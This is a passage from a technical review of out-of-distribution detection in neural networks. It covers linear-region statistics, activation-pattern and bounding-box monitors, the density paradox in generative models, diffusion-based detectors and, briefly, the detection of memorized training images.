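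The theorem requires unbounded inputs, but image pixels lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues therefore multiplied images of uniform noise by a growing factor until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for an MNIST network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 28.1 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers). When they moved the scaled images back into the permitted pixel range, at least 98.7% of them still had confidence above 95% in each of the four networks.

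The theorem doesn't show how well confidence works on more realistic images. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) reports that a digit classifier assigned about 4,000 of 10,000 clothing pictures from the Fashion-MNIST dataset to a digit with at least 95% probability. But in Hein and colleagues' experiments, the confidence of an MNIST network separated digits from Fashion-MNIST images with a ROC-AUC of 97.2%. The confidence of a CIFAR-10 network separated CIFAR-10 images from SVHN images with a ROC-AUC of 85.0%.

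Training can improve these results but doesn't remove the underlying problem. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on noise images and on the nearby images that the network classified most confidently. This raised the ROC-AUC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 85.0% to 98.1%, but the ROC-AUC against CIFAR-100, which is more similar to CIFAR-10, stayed at about 85%. The CIFAR-10 network was still as overconfident as before on noise that was scaled up enough, though the median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

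### Consequences for partition statistics

Once a ray has entered its final region, only boundary distance and the number of nearby boundaries can still indicate how far out a point lies, because the other statistics are constant within a region. Boundary distance rises from 0.212 at (0.9, 0.4) to 4 at (9, 4) and 8 at (18, 8). Both statistics fail along rays parallel or nearly parallel to a boundary, as with the remote point (0.1, 40) in the previous section.

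Under the theorem, a detector based on region identity could still work if the final region of a ray contains no training data. A monitor that stores the regions of all training inputs could then flag every point in that final region. This fails in the toy example because the final region contains (0.9, 0.4), a familiar point.

The theorem still applies to networks with batch normalization, which uses fixed averages after training and is therefore an affine map for each unit. Layer normalization, which is common in transformers, rescales each vector by its own spread, so the result is no longer piecewise affine. Dividing the toy network's three scores by the length of the score vector has a similar effect. The confidence is then 46% at (0.9, 0.4), 41% at (9, 4) and 42% at (18, 8). This division removes the growth in confidence, but it also removes the growth in magnitude that could have revealed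 how far away the points are.

Batch normalization may make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. *Out-of-distribution detection based on subspace projection of high-dimensional features* (2024) compares the angles of feature vectors before and after batch normalization and ReLU. Familiar and unfamiliar images barely overlapped in the raw output of the convolutional layer. After both operations, the familiar images formed a tighter cluster, but the unfamiliar ones moved closer to it and the overlap grew.

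### Region sizes on and off the data manifold

The SplineCam study directly measured regions around familiar and unfamiliar points. Humayun and colleagues trained eight-layer convolutional networks of three widths on CIFAR-10. They placed 55 small, randomly oriented squares in the input space and computed the average area of the regions inside each one. Of these squares, 25 were centred on training images, 25 on test images and 5 on random locations off the data manifold, the part of the space where real images lie.

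During training, the average area of the regions fell around both training and test images. Around the random locations, it fell considerably in the narrowest network and much less in the widest. After 100 epochs, the regions in every network were larger around the random locations than around real images. Humayun and colleagues plot this difference but don't state its size.

The result agrees with the idea that local complexity is low far from the data. But the study sets no threshold and reports no ROC-AUC, so it doesn't provide a detector. It also used only five unfamiliar points, so each would account for a fifth of any ROC-AUC. Random locations are an easy test because they don't resemble a new class or a corrupted photograph. The difference may not even hold for random points in general, since Hanin and Rolnick found similar average boundary distances for MNIST images and for noise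 with matching pixel statistics.

A detector that used region size would need a separate threshold for each network. On the same slice of the MNIST input space, the average region area was 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ in a fully connected network and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ in a convolutional one, a 28-fold difference. The orientation of the slice matters less. In a test of five images with 20 orientations each, the average area varied 13 to 30 times less between orientations than the areas of individual regions did within a slice. A single slice may therefore be enough, but computing it took about seven minutes per image for VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG16.

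### Monitors that store activation patterns

Checking whether an input's region is familiar is much cheaper than measuring the region. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a monitor for a single ReLU layer close to the output:

1. After training, send the training images through the network again.
2. For each class, store the activation patterns of all images that the network classifies correctly.
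3. Add every pattern within a Hamming distance of γ from a stored one. The Hamming distance is the number of units in which two patterns differ.
4. In operation, raise an alarm if the new input's pattern is not in the set for the predicted class.

The developers choose γ with a validation set. If γ is too small, ordinary images trigger alarms, and if it is too large, almost no inputs do. The monitor stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact structure whose lookup time grows only in proportion to the number of units.

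Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on ordinary validation images and counted how many of the flagged images the network had misclassified. For MNIST, they monitored a layer of 40 units. For German traffic signs, they monitored only the stop sign class and a quarter of the layer's 84 units, chosen for their influence on the output.

| Dataset | γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that were misclassified |
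|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| MNIST | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |
| Traffic signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 15.00% | 19.44% |
| Traffic signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

The MNIST network misclassified 1.19% of the images, so at γ = 2 a flagged image was about 27 times as likely to be misclassified as an average one. But the monitor missed most errors at that setting. With misclassified images as the positives, the figures imply a TPR of 69% at an FPR of 6.9% for γ = 0, 37% at 1.6% for γ = 1, and 16% at 0.4% for γ = 2. Unusual patterns were therefore associated with errors. The experiment is weak evidence about OOD detection because all of the images came from the same source as the training data.

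Cheng and colleagues emphasize that an alarm from the monitor guarantees that no stored pattern for the predicted class lies within distance γ of the input's pattern. The input may still be familiar, because an ordinary image can produce a new pattern if a few units are close to switching on or off.

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) addresses such false alarms. The method computes how far each unit's value could move if the input, or the output of an earlier layer, changed by up to Δ in each coordinate. If the value could cross the threshold, the monitor accepts both "on" and "off" for that unit. At (0.9, 0.4) in the toy network, a change of up to 0.2 in each input can move the third pre-activation anywhere between −0.1 and 0.7, so the monitor accepts either state for the third unit but requires the other two to be on. The monitor, which otherwise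 uses only region identity, thus takes some account of distance to the boundary.

Cheng tested the method on a laboratory race track with a network that steered using camera images. The false alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the detection rate for dark conditions, a construction site and ice on the track stayed about the same. Cheng doesn't report that detection rate, but notes that some monitors with no false alarms rarely raised any alarm.

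### Wide layers and graded distances

In a wide layer, almost every input has a new pattern. The traffic sign monitor covered only 21 units, yet a third of the ordinary validation images produced patterns it hadn't stored. Suppose, for a familiar image, each unit has an independent 1% chance of differing from the closest stored pattern. The probability of an exact match is then 67% in a layer of 40 units, but about 10⁻¹⁸ in a layer of 4,096 units, the size of each of two layers in VGG16. The expected Hamming distance in the wider layer is 41, so a tolerance of two or three units would be useless. Binary decision diagrams also become impractical beyond about 200 units.

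Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022) avoid both problems in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*. They store all training patterns as plain lists of bits and give each new input a graded score, the Hamming distance from its pattern to the nearest stored one. A graphics card can make these comparisons in parallel.

Convolutional layers need an extra step because each channel applies the same small filter at every position of the image and so produces many values. Olber and colleagues reduce each channel to its maximum or average value and set its bit to 1 if this value exceeds a percentile threshold. The bits mark strongly active channels but don't record which units are on at each position, so they don't identify the linear region.

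The evaluation used seven image datasets and two networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50. Each of the 308 experiments used one dataset for training, a second as unfamiliar data for tuning the detector, and a third as unfamiliar data for testing it. This is stricter than tuning and testing on the same unfamiliar data. The table gives the average ROC-AUC for the binary patterns and three other methods. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's activations are from the nearest class average, taking into account how the activations vary together. ODIN uses the classifier's confidence after rescaling the scores and slightly changing the input. ReAct caps unusually large activations before computing a score from the output.

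| Detector | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary patterns | 91.4% | 85.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 88.4% | 84.6% |
| ODIN | 86.5% | 85.6% |
| ReAct | 81.2% | 84.6% |

The lead on ResNet-50 is too small to mean much, especially since Olber and colleagues selected the reported configurations by their results on the same benchmark. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. For VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, binary patterns reached 83.6%, behind Mahalanobis distance at 88.7% and ODIN at 91.5%. For VGG16 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, binary patterns reached 92.9% and Mahalanobis distance 84.3%. Binary patterns were also faster on VGG16, taking 0.008 seconds per image compared with 0.217 for Mahalanobis distance.

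Performance depends heavily on the choice of layer and threshold. Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2023) report results for one layer of a VGG16 network trained on Fashion-MNIST in *Supplementary material for Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*. With the threshold at the 30th percentile, the detector separated familiar images from MNIST digits with 83% accuracy and from random noise with 67%. At the 90th percentile, accuracy was 64% for digits and 79% for noise. The best setting depends on the kind of unfamiliar input, which developers usually don't know in advance.

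### Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring

An alternative to storing patterns is to store the range of values that each unit takes on familiar data. These ranges form a box in the space of activations. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, combine this older idea with information from the partition. Their method, BBAS, works as follows for a convolutional network:

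1. For each channel in the chosen layers, compute the active fraction over all image positions and the smallest and largest pre-activation. Add the features from the layer just before the class scores. Divide each layer's list of minima, its list of maxima and the final features by their lengths.
2. Within each class, group the training images whose active fractions are similar. The number of groups is about the square root of the number of images, which gives roughly 70 groups for a CIFAR-10 class with 5,000 images.
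3. For each group, record the minimum and maximum of every variable. These limits define the group's box.
4. For a new input, count how many variables fall outside each box of the predicted class, or add up the distances by which they do. The smallest result over the boxes is the anomaly score.

Another version computes the score for every class and averages the results, weighted by the class probabilities. This helps when the classifier is uncertain about the class.

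In a fully connected ReLU network, every monitored unit is affine within a region, so a box is a set of linear inequalities there and accepts a convex piece of the region. A box that spans several regions accepts one such piece from each. Grouping images with similar activation patterns keeps the box from spanning too many regions. Yahiaoui and colleagues note that dividing by the length, as they do for image classifiers, gives the pieces curved boundaries. This division also makes the detector less sensitive to changes in overall magnitude.

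In the toy network, a box can detect an unfamiliar input that a pattern monitor misses. Suppose a box covers the familiar points (0.9, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.3), without dividing by the length. Its limits are 0.3 to 0.9 for the first pre-activation, 0.3 to 0.4 for the second and −0.4 to 0.3 for the third. At the remote point (0.1, 40), the pre-activations are 0.1, 40 and 39.1, which all lie outside the box, by a total distance of 78.6. A pattern monitor would not flag this point, because all three units are on, just as they are at (0.9, 0.4).

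### Comparison with detectors that use activation values

Yahiaoui and colleagues tested BBAS on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that provides trained classifiers and divides the unfamiliar images into two groups, "far" and "near". For CIFAR-10, the far group consists of MNIST, SVHN, textures and photographs of places, and the near group of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. For ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, the far group includes iNaturalist photographs of plants, and the near group contains new classes that resemble the known ones.

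The table gives ROC-AUC followed by FPR95, the share of familiar images flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. The nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to the closest training images in activation space. Relative Mahalanobis distance is a stronger variant of the Mahalanobis detector. ASH and SCALE are successors of ReAct that modify the activations before computing a score from the output. ASH keeps only the strongest activations and rescales them, while SCALE rescales without discarding any. The BBAS row shows the weighted version that sums distances.

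| Detector | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet-1K, far | ImageNet-1K, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 90.7 / 31.7 | 88.0 / 48.2 | 85.2 / 51.5 | 76.0 / 65.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 89.7 / 32.2 | 84.2 / 49.9 | 74.3 / 62.9 | 55.4 / 85.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 92.2 / 25.4 | 89.8 / 38.9 | 86.4 / 40.9 | 77.0 / 65.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.0 / 24.3 | 90.6 / 34.0 | 90.2 / 34.1 | 71.1 / 70.9 |
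| ASH | 78.5 / 79.0 | 75.3 / 86.8 | 95.7 / 19.5 | 78.2 / 63.3 |
| SCALE | 86.4 / – | 84.8 / – | 96.5 / 16.5 | 81.4 / 59.8 |
| BBAS | 95.1 / 18.0 | 90.8 / 34.0 | 95.1 / 22.7 | 77.9 / 68.0 |

BBAS is the most consistent detector in the table. On far images, it performs best for CIFAR-10 and comes close to ASH and SCALE for ImageNet-1K, although those two do worse than plain confidence on CIFAR-10. On near images, its advantage over nearest neighbours disappears for CIFAR-10, and SCALE performs best for ImageNet-1K. All of these detectors would raise too many false alarms to deploy comfortably against new classes that resemble the known ones. On ImageNet-1K, even SCALE flags about 60% of familiar images when set to catch 95% of these new classes.

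BBAS also works on two image transformers trained on ImageNet-1K. On near images, the weighted version that counts violations reached 82.3% and 83.0%, compared with 80.1% and 78.3% for relative Mahalanobis distance. For these networks, both the boxes and the groups use the output values of the last block rather than active fractions, so the result supports bounding boxes as a method but provides no evidence for partition statistics.

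*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) describes another recent approach based on values. It starts from the matrix that turns the last activations into class scores. In ResNet-50, this matrix maps 2,048 activations to 1,000 scores, so at least 1,048 independent directions have no effect on the scores. The method splits each activation vector into a component that strongly affects the scores and one that hardly does. It compares the second component with the same component for training images, applies a ReAct-style modification to the first, and combines the two results.

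Zöngür and colleagues found that the component with little effect on the scores separated far images better than the full activations did. They attribute this to the training objective, which pushes even unfamiliar inputs towards the known classes but leaves the other directions largely untouched. The combined method reached state-of-the-art results on several benchmarks. The main BBAS comparison includes neither this method nor ReAct, so it doesn't show which method is best. The finding also reveals a weakness in computing local scaling and local rank from the class scores. The final matrix removes the directions that have no effect on the scores, so the two statistics contain no information about how activations vary along them.

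### What is lost in on/off bits

Storing each activation as one bit instead of a 32-bit number reduces the memory needed for 50,000 training images and 512 channels from about 102 megabytes to 3.2 megabytes. It is less clear whether the bits keep enough information for detection.

Olber and colleagues argue that the on/off pattern of ReLU units is enough to detect unfamiliar inputs, without the activation values. A unit that is off for a training image receives no weight update from it, so the pattern records which units learned from the image. But their derivation also shows that the update to an active unit's weights is proportional to the values coming from the previous layer. Two images with the same pattern can therefore affect training very differently, and it doesn't follow that the values are redundant.

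Several detectors depend on the size of activations, which on/off bits discard. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that familiar images are much more likely than unfamiliar ones to produce a few very strong activations within a channel. A channel with ten of its 64 positions on has the same active fraction whether all ten values are weak or one is very large. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) combines each unit's output with its influence on the decision and compares the result with the range seen on familiar data. This detector beat 21 earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K.

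Large activations can also mislead a detector. ReLU networks can produce very high activations far from the training data, and *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* presents ReAct as a remedy. A method that ignores magnitude avoids this problem, which may be one reason why binary patterns outperformed ReAct in Olber and colleagues' experiments.

Yahiaoui and colleagues made the most direct comparison, building boxes from one type of variable at a time. The table gives the ROC-AUC.

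| Variables in the box | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active fraction | 95.8% | 90.2% | 87.2% | 72.1% |
| Minimum | 94.3% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 77.9% |
| Maximum | 93.3% | 89.7% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
| Features before the scores | 92.5% | 90.0% | 83.5% | 79.6% |
| All combined | 94.5% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The active fraction did best on far images for CIFAR-10, where it beat even all variables combined. It did worst by a wide margin on near images for CIFAR-100, where it trailed the features before the scores by 7.5 percentage points. This is probably because textures and digits change how often each filter responds, while a new class of animal or vehicle has much the same edges and surfaces as the known classes. Telling new classes from known ones takes finer information about how strongly the later features respond.

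This active fraction is much more detailed than the single number per layer defined earlier, because each of several hundred channels has its own fraction. The comparison also leaves out overall magnitude, since the minima, maxima and features are all divided by their lengths. Grouping the training images by active fraction made little difference. Yahiaoui and colleagues tried four grouping variables, which all gave between 94.1% and 94.5% on far images for CIFAR-10.

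Both this experiment and the one by Olber and colleagues summarize each channel of a convolutional network over all positions instead of testing the exact activation pattern. A pattern with one bit per position would change whenever an object moved slightly within the image. The detectors that work on modern image classifiers therefore use coarse summaries of the partition, usually together with activation values, and don't check whether an input falls in a familiar linear region.

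## Detecting unfamiliar inputs to an image generator

An image generator learns the distribution of its training images, whereas a classifier learns only what separates its classes. Many generators can also compute a probability density for any image, including one they didn't produce. However, detectors that flag low-density images as unfamiliar do far worse than guessing on some pairs of datasets.

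### The likelihood paradox

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, tested density as a detector for two kinds of generator, normalizing flows and diffusion models. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that turns a random latent z into an image x. Each image has exactly one latent, so the image's log-density is the latent's log-density minus the log of the flow's local volume scaling. A diffusion model behaves like a flow made of many small steps, so its density follows from a similar formula.

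Density failed to detect house numbers from SVHN as unfamiliar to models trained on CIFAR-10. Its ROC-AUC was 6.3% for a flow and 6.4% for a diffusion model. For the flow, the house number had a higher density than the CIFAR-10 image in about 94% of pairs. When the datasets were swapped, density detected CIFAR-10 images with a ROC-AUC of 98.7% for a flow and 99.6% for a diffusion model.

The diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned a higher density to SVHN images, which show house numbers, than to its own samples in practically every pair. High density should mean that a model often generates such images, yet models trained on CIFAR-10 never generate house numbers. Kamkari and colleagues set out to explain how both observations can be true.

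### Density, volume and dimension

Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region can have a high density and still hold almost no probability if it is thin enough. Kamkari and colleagues illustrate this with two Gaussian clouds in three dimensions. The familiar cloud is a flat disc, with spread σ in two directions and a tiny spread ε in the third. The unfamiliar cloud is a thread, with spread σ in one direction and ε in the other two, and it holds a small share δ of the probability.

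With σ = 1, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, the density at the centre of the thread is ten times as high as at the centre of the disc. But the thread's volume is 10,000 times smaller, so only one sample in a thousand comes from it. The disc has a local intrinsic dimension (LID) of 2, and the thread has an LID of 1. The volume of each region in this example is proportional to ε³(σ/ε)^LID. High density together with low LID is therefore a sign that a region holds little probability.

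This also explains why the paradox occurs in only one direction. If the unfamiliar images are more complex than the training images, they vary in more directions and fill more volume. A high density over that volume would imply a high probability, so the model would generate such images.

The account does not explain why a model raises the density of house-number images. For flows, Kamkari and colleagues point to earlier findings that the networks respond mainly to local pixel correlations, which many kinds of image share. They know of no conclusive explanation for diffusion models.

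### A detector with two thresholds

The detector by Kamkari and colleagues flags an image if its log-density is below one threshold or its local intrinsic dimension is below another.

For a flow, they estimate the dimension by counting the singular values of the local matrix above a cut-off. An invertible network's matrix formally has full rank, but many of its singular values are practically zero. For a diffusion model, they adapt a method by Stanczuk and colleagues that finds the directions leading back towards likely images. This method needs more noisy copies of an image than the image has pixel values, so a 32 × 32 colour image requires over 3,072 evaluations of the model, which is too slow for most monitors.

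Kamkari and colleagues choose the cut-off for singular values so that the average estimate for 80 training images matches a simpler estimate based on each image's nearest neighbours. For the flow trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the ROC-AUC against SVHN from 73.0% with a fixed, very small cut-off to 93.6%.

The table gives the ROC-AUC in percent, first for the flow model and then for the diffusion model. Low values of either statistic count as suspicious.

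| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Density alone | Dimension alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 7.3 / 24.0 | 95.1 / 91.2 | 95.1 / 91.2 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 100 / 99.6 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 100 / 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.3 / 6.4 | 93.6 / 94.4 | 93.6 / 94.4 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.7 / 99.6 | 1.4 / 0.5 | 98.7 / 99.6 |

Dimension alone fails as badly as density alone, but on the opposite pairs. The combined rule performs as well as the better of the two in every row, so developers don't need to know in advance whether unfamiliar images will be simpler or more complex than the training images.

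Kamkari and colleagues' combined ROC-AUC is somewhat optimistic because of how they choose thresholds. Many pairs of thresholds give the same FPR, and they use the pair with the highest TPR, which they can identify only with labelled unfamiliar images. With one threshold set too low to trigger, the rule uses only the other statistic, so the combined figure should never be much worse than the better single one. Anyone deploying the monitor would have to set both thresholds using familiar images alone, but they could still limit false positives. If each threshold flags 0.5% of familiar images, the two together flag at most 1%.

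Adding the two signals into a single score works less well. An older method adds an image's compressed file size to its log-density, to compensate for the high density of simple images. In tests by Kamkari and colleagues, it reached 83.5% for a flow trained on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. For a flow trained on SVHN against CIFAR-10, it reached only 77.1%, while density alone reached 98.7%. The two-threshold rule also did worse when Kamkari and colleagues replaced dimension with the size of the density's gradient, reaching only 72.2% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

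The detector can't recognize new classes that resemble the known ones. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the ROC-AUC was about 56% for both models. Against Tiny ImageNet, it was 49.1% for the flow model and 45.8% for the diffusion model. This fits the explanation, since sets of photographs with similar visual complexity should differ little in density or dimension.

### Points on and off the data

In their 2025 study of generators, Humayun and colleagues tested whether local scaling, local rank and local complexity differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They started with the small diffusion model trained on a dinosaur-shaped set of points. Its input space is a plane, so they could compute the statistics across a grid. They counted points within 0.05 units of the training data as on the data and all others as off it.

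After enough training, points on the data had lower scaling, lower rank and higher complexity at low noise levels than points off the data. The largest gap between the two group averages grew during training, across checkpoints from 23 to 125,000 steps. The gap also depended on the noise level given to the model and was widest at about 17% of the maximum. A detector would therefore need a well-trained model and a suitable noise level.

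The comparison doesn't test difficult cases separately. A point 0.06 units from the data and a point several units away both count as off the data, so the averages for points on and off the data can differ even if the nearer off-data points have statistics similar to those of points on the data.

Humayun and colleagues then used a Stable Diffusion network trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits. At various noise levels, they used t-tests to compare the local scaling of images from the network's own domain with that of images from other datasets. The differences were statistically significant at lower noise levels.

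A t-test shows whether the averages of two groups differ by more than chance would explain, but not whether a single image can be assigned to the right group. Suppose local scaling follows a normal distribution in both groups, with averages only 0.1 standard deviations apart. With 10,000 images per group, the t-statistic is about 7, which is very strong evidence of a difference. Yet the ROC-AUC is only 53%, because the two distributions overlap almost completely. More images would increase the t-statistic but leave the ROC-AUC unchanged. The averages would have to be about 1.8 standard deviations apart for a ROC-AUC of 90%.

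Humayun and colleagues report no ROC-AUC, threshold or error rate for any of their out-of-distribution experiments. *On The Local Geometry of Deep Generative Manifolds*, a workshop abstract about this work, describes detection only as a possible application.

### A slice through Stable Diffusion's latent space

Stable Diffusion's latent space has too many dimensions to map completely, so Humayun and colleagues generated one latent for each of the prompts "a cat", "a dog" and "a fox" and studied the plane through these three points. They computed the statistics on a grid of 512 × 512 latents and decoded some of them into images.

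The images inside the triangle formed by the three latents were recognizable, though some had artifacts. Local complexity and local scaling were higher inside the triangle than outside, and local rank was lower. The images broke down farther from the triangle. The 20 latents with the lowest scaling and the 20 with the highest rank all lay outside the decoder's domain.

So complexity and rank behaved as they did in the dinosaur model, but local scaling did the opposite. A monitor that flagged high local scaling, based on the dinosaur model's results, would accept the broken images and flag the recognizable ones.

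One likely reason is that the two experiments measured different kinds of network. The dinosaur model removes noise, so it pulls nearby points towards the data and shrinks the volume around them. The decoder turns latents into pixels and may respond most strongly where small changes to a latent alter visible detail.

The low scaling outside the triangle also resembles the likelihood paradox. If all latents were equally likely, the low scaling would imply a high density for the broken images, but Stable Diffusion rarely if ever produces the latents that lead to them.

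### X-rays and corrupted photographs

In *Understanding the Local Geometry of Generative Model Manifolds*, an earlier version of the study, Humayun, Amara and colleagues (2024) compared 20,000 ImageNet photographs with 20,000 chest X-rays. They encoded both sets as Stable Diffusion latents and computed the decoder's statistics. On average, the X-rays had higher local scaling and local rank. Local rank almost separated the two groups, which makes it the most promising single statistic in these experiments. However, X-rays are a very easy test because they differ from photographs in colour, texture and subject.

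In their 2025 study, Humayun and colleagues tested milder changes by applying 16 corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to 10,000 ImageNet images. Noise, which adds fine detail, raised local scaling. Blur and other corruptions that remove fine detail or narrow the colour range lowered it. The researchers suggest that such corruptions average out differences and so move images closer to the mean of all images.

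Local scaling also varied among uncorrupted photographs, and tended to be higher for those with busier backgrounds. Local scaling may therefore measure visual detail more than familiarity. A sharp photograph of a plain wall could have the same local scaling as a blurred photograph of a forest.

### Why a one-sided threshold fails

The table shows how the statistics of unfamiliar or altered inputs differed from those of familiar ones. A dash means the experiment gives no clear direction for that statistic.

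| Unfamiliar or altered inputs | Local scaling | Local rank | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points off the data, dinosaur model | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Latents outside the triangle | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Chest X-rays | Higher | Higher | – |
| Photographs with added noise | Higher | – | – |
| Blurred photographs | Lower | – | – |

Suppose the local scaling of images has an average of 0 for familiar images, 2 for noisy ones and −2 for blurred ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If high values count as suspicious, the ROC-AUC is 92% for noisy images but 8% for blurred ones. If the unfamiliar images are half noisy and half blurred, it is 50%, even though most of them have unusual values.

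A two-sided rule scores each image by its distance from the average for familiar images. In this example, its ROC-AUC is 85% for each kind of corruption. At a 5% false positive rate, it detects 52% of blurred images and 52% of noisy ones, whereas the one-sided rule detects 64% of noisy images and almost no blurred ones.

A two-sided rule needs a sample of familiar inputs to establish the normal range. Developers must compute the sample's values with the same network, noise level and random projection that they use for new inputs. The rule still misses unfamiliar images whose values fall in the normal range, such as one that is both blurred and noisy. It also raises false alarms on familiar photographs that are unusually plain or busy.

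A joint rule could avoid some of these errors by learning which combinations of values are normal. For example, it could compare an image's local scaling with that of familiar images that have a similar amount of visual detail. Humayun and colleagues provide some support for combining statistics. They used UMAP, which arranges high-dimensional data in a plane, to plot the combined statistics of ordinary photographs, noisy photographs and chest X-rays, and the three groups formed separate clusters. But UMAP can distort distances, and the plot gives no false alarm rate.

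A joint rule may still be needed, even though local rank shifts in the same direction in all three comparisons in the table. Kamkari and colleagues found that local intrinsic dimension, which is closely related to rank, was lower for the unfamiliar images in two of their four pairs and higher in the other two.

### Local scaling as a measured detector

Liang, Chen and Lai (2026), in *Geometric Decoupling*, report ROC-AUCs for local scaling in the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 3.5. They generated 500 images from ordinary prompts and 500 from prompts for anomalies such as a melting chair or a chicken with teeth. They also computed a statistic they call local complexity, which measures how quickly the latent direction with the strongest effect on the image rotates from one point to the next, rather than counting regions.

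Liang and colleagues conclude that local scaling, with a ROC-AUC of 19.9%, and their version of complexity, with 42.7%, both fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. They obtained 81.6% by dividing complexity by the amount of fine detail in the image change along the strongest direction.

But local scaling's ROC-AUC of 19.9% is far from chance. Only the assumed direction was wrong, and treating low scaling as suspicious instead gives 80.1% on these images, nearly as good as the ratio. Liang and colleagues state that anomalous prompts sharply increase both scaling and complexity, which is hard to reconcile with two ROC-AUCs below 50%.

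The rank correlation between local scaling and the fine detail along the strongest direction was 0.84 for ordinary prompts and 0.82 for anomalous ones. This supports the link between local scaling and visual detail and suggests that the link is about as strong for unusual images as for ordinary ones.

### Newer detectors based on diffusion models

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, developed a detector that doesn't assume a direction. Its statistic is

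T(x) = ‖∇log p(x)‖² / κ(x),

where ∇log p is the gradient of the log-density and κ is its total curvature. A diffusion model learns the gradient directly, and κ comes from the trace of the network's matrix of derivatives. It is therefore a statistic of the local linear map, like scaling and rank, but much cheaper to estimate.

For a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, T is ‖x‖²/d. If d = 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image, T is within a few percent of 1 for nearly all samples. T is 0 at the centre, where the density is highest, and well above 1 far from the centre. Points at both extremes are atypical, but a detector based on density alone would rate the centre as the most familiar point.

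*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that the values of T are consistent for familiar images and deviate for unfamiliar ones. The values for real images need not be close to 1, so Barkley and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the distribution of T over familiar images and flag values that are rare under this curve. For images, they do this at two noise levels and use the more suspicious result. SCOPED outperformed most other diffusion-based detectors and came close to the best ones, with about a tenth of the model evaluations.

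Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, instead look for a statistic that shifts in the same direction whenever an input is unfamiliar. They add noise to an image and estimate how uncertain the model is about the original. This uncertainty is a covariance matrix equal to the noise variance times the denoiser's matrix of derivatives. The detector adds up its largest eigenvalues at several noise levels, and a high total suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

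For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the eigenvalue total was higher for unfamiliar images from both CIFAR-100 and SVHN than for CIFAR-10 images. The size of the log-density's gradient overlapped heavily between CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images, and was lower for SVHN images than for CIFAR-10 images. Shoushtari and colleagues report a ROC-AUC up to 5% higher than that of the best competing method.

They also argue that theory guarantees the direction, but their argument shows only that, on unfamiliar images, a denoiser trained on familiar data makes larger errors on average than one trained on the unfamiliar data. A monitor has only the first denoiser and must compare its results on familiar and unfamiliar images. For example, suppose the familiar data are single numbers from a standard normal distribution, and the added noise has a variance of 1. The best denoiser halves its input, with an average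 squared error of 1/2. If every unfamiliar number is 0, the same denoiser's average squared error on them is only 1/4. Its derivative is 1/2 everywhere, so the eigenvalue cannot distinguish familiar numbers from unfamiliar ones.

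## Detecting memorized training samples

An image generator memorizes a training sample when it reproduces that sample closely instead of producing a new image of the same kind. Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* that a model becomes less useful the more it copies, and that copying creates privacy and legal risks. Training data may contain private information, and "substantial similarity" between a generated image and a training image is one of the criteria for copyright infringement.

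### Exact copies, templates and odd labels

An exact copy is nearly identical to a training image. A template copy repeats a fixed part of the image, such as the layout of a poster, while other details vary. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, take this distinction from earlier work by Webster and call both kinds verbatim memorization. They contrast it with concept memorization, where the outputs also vary in only a few ways, such as an object's pose or the lighting, but the variation affects the whole image.

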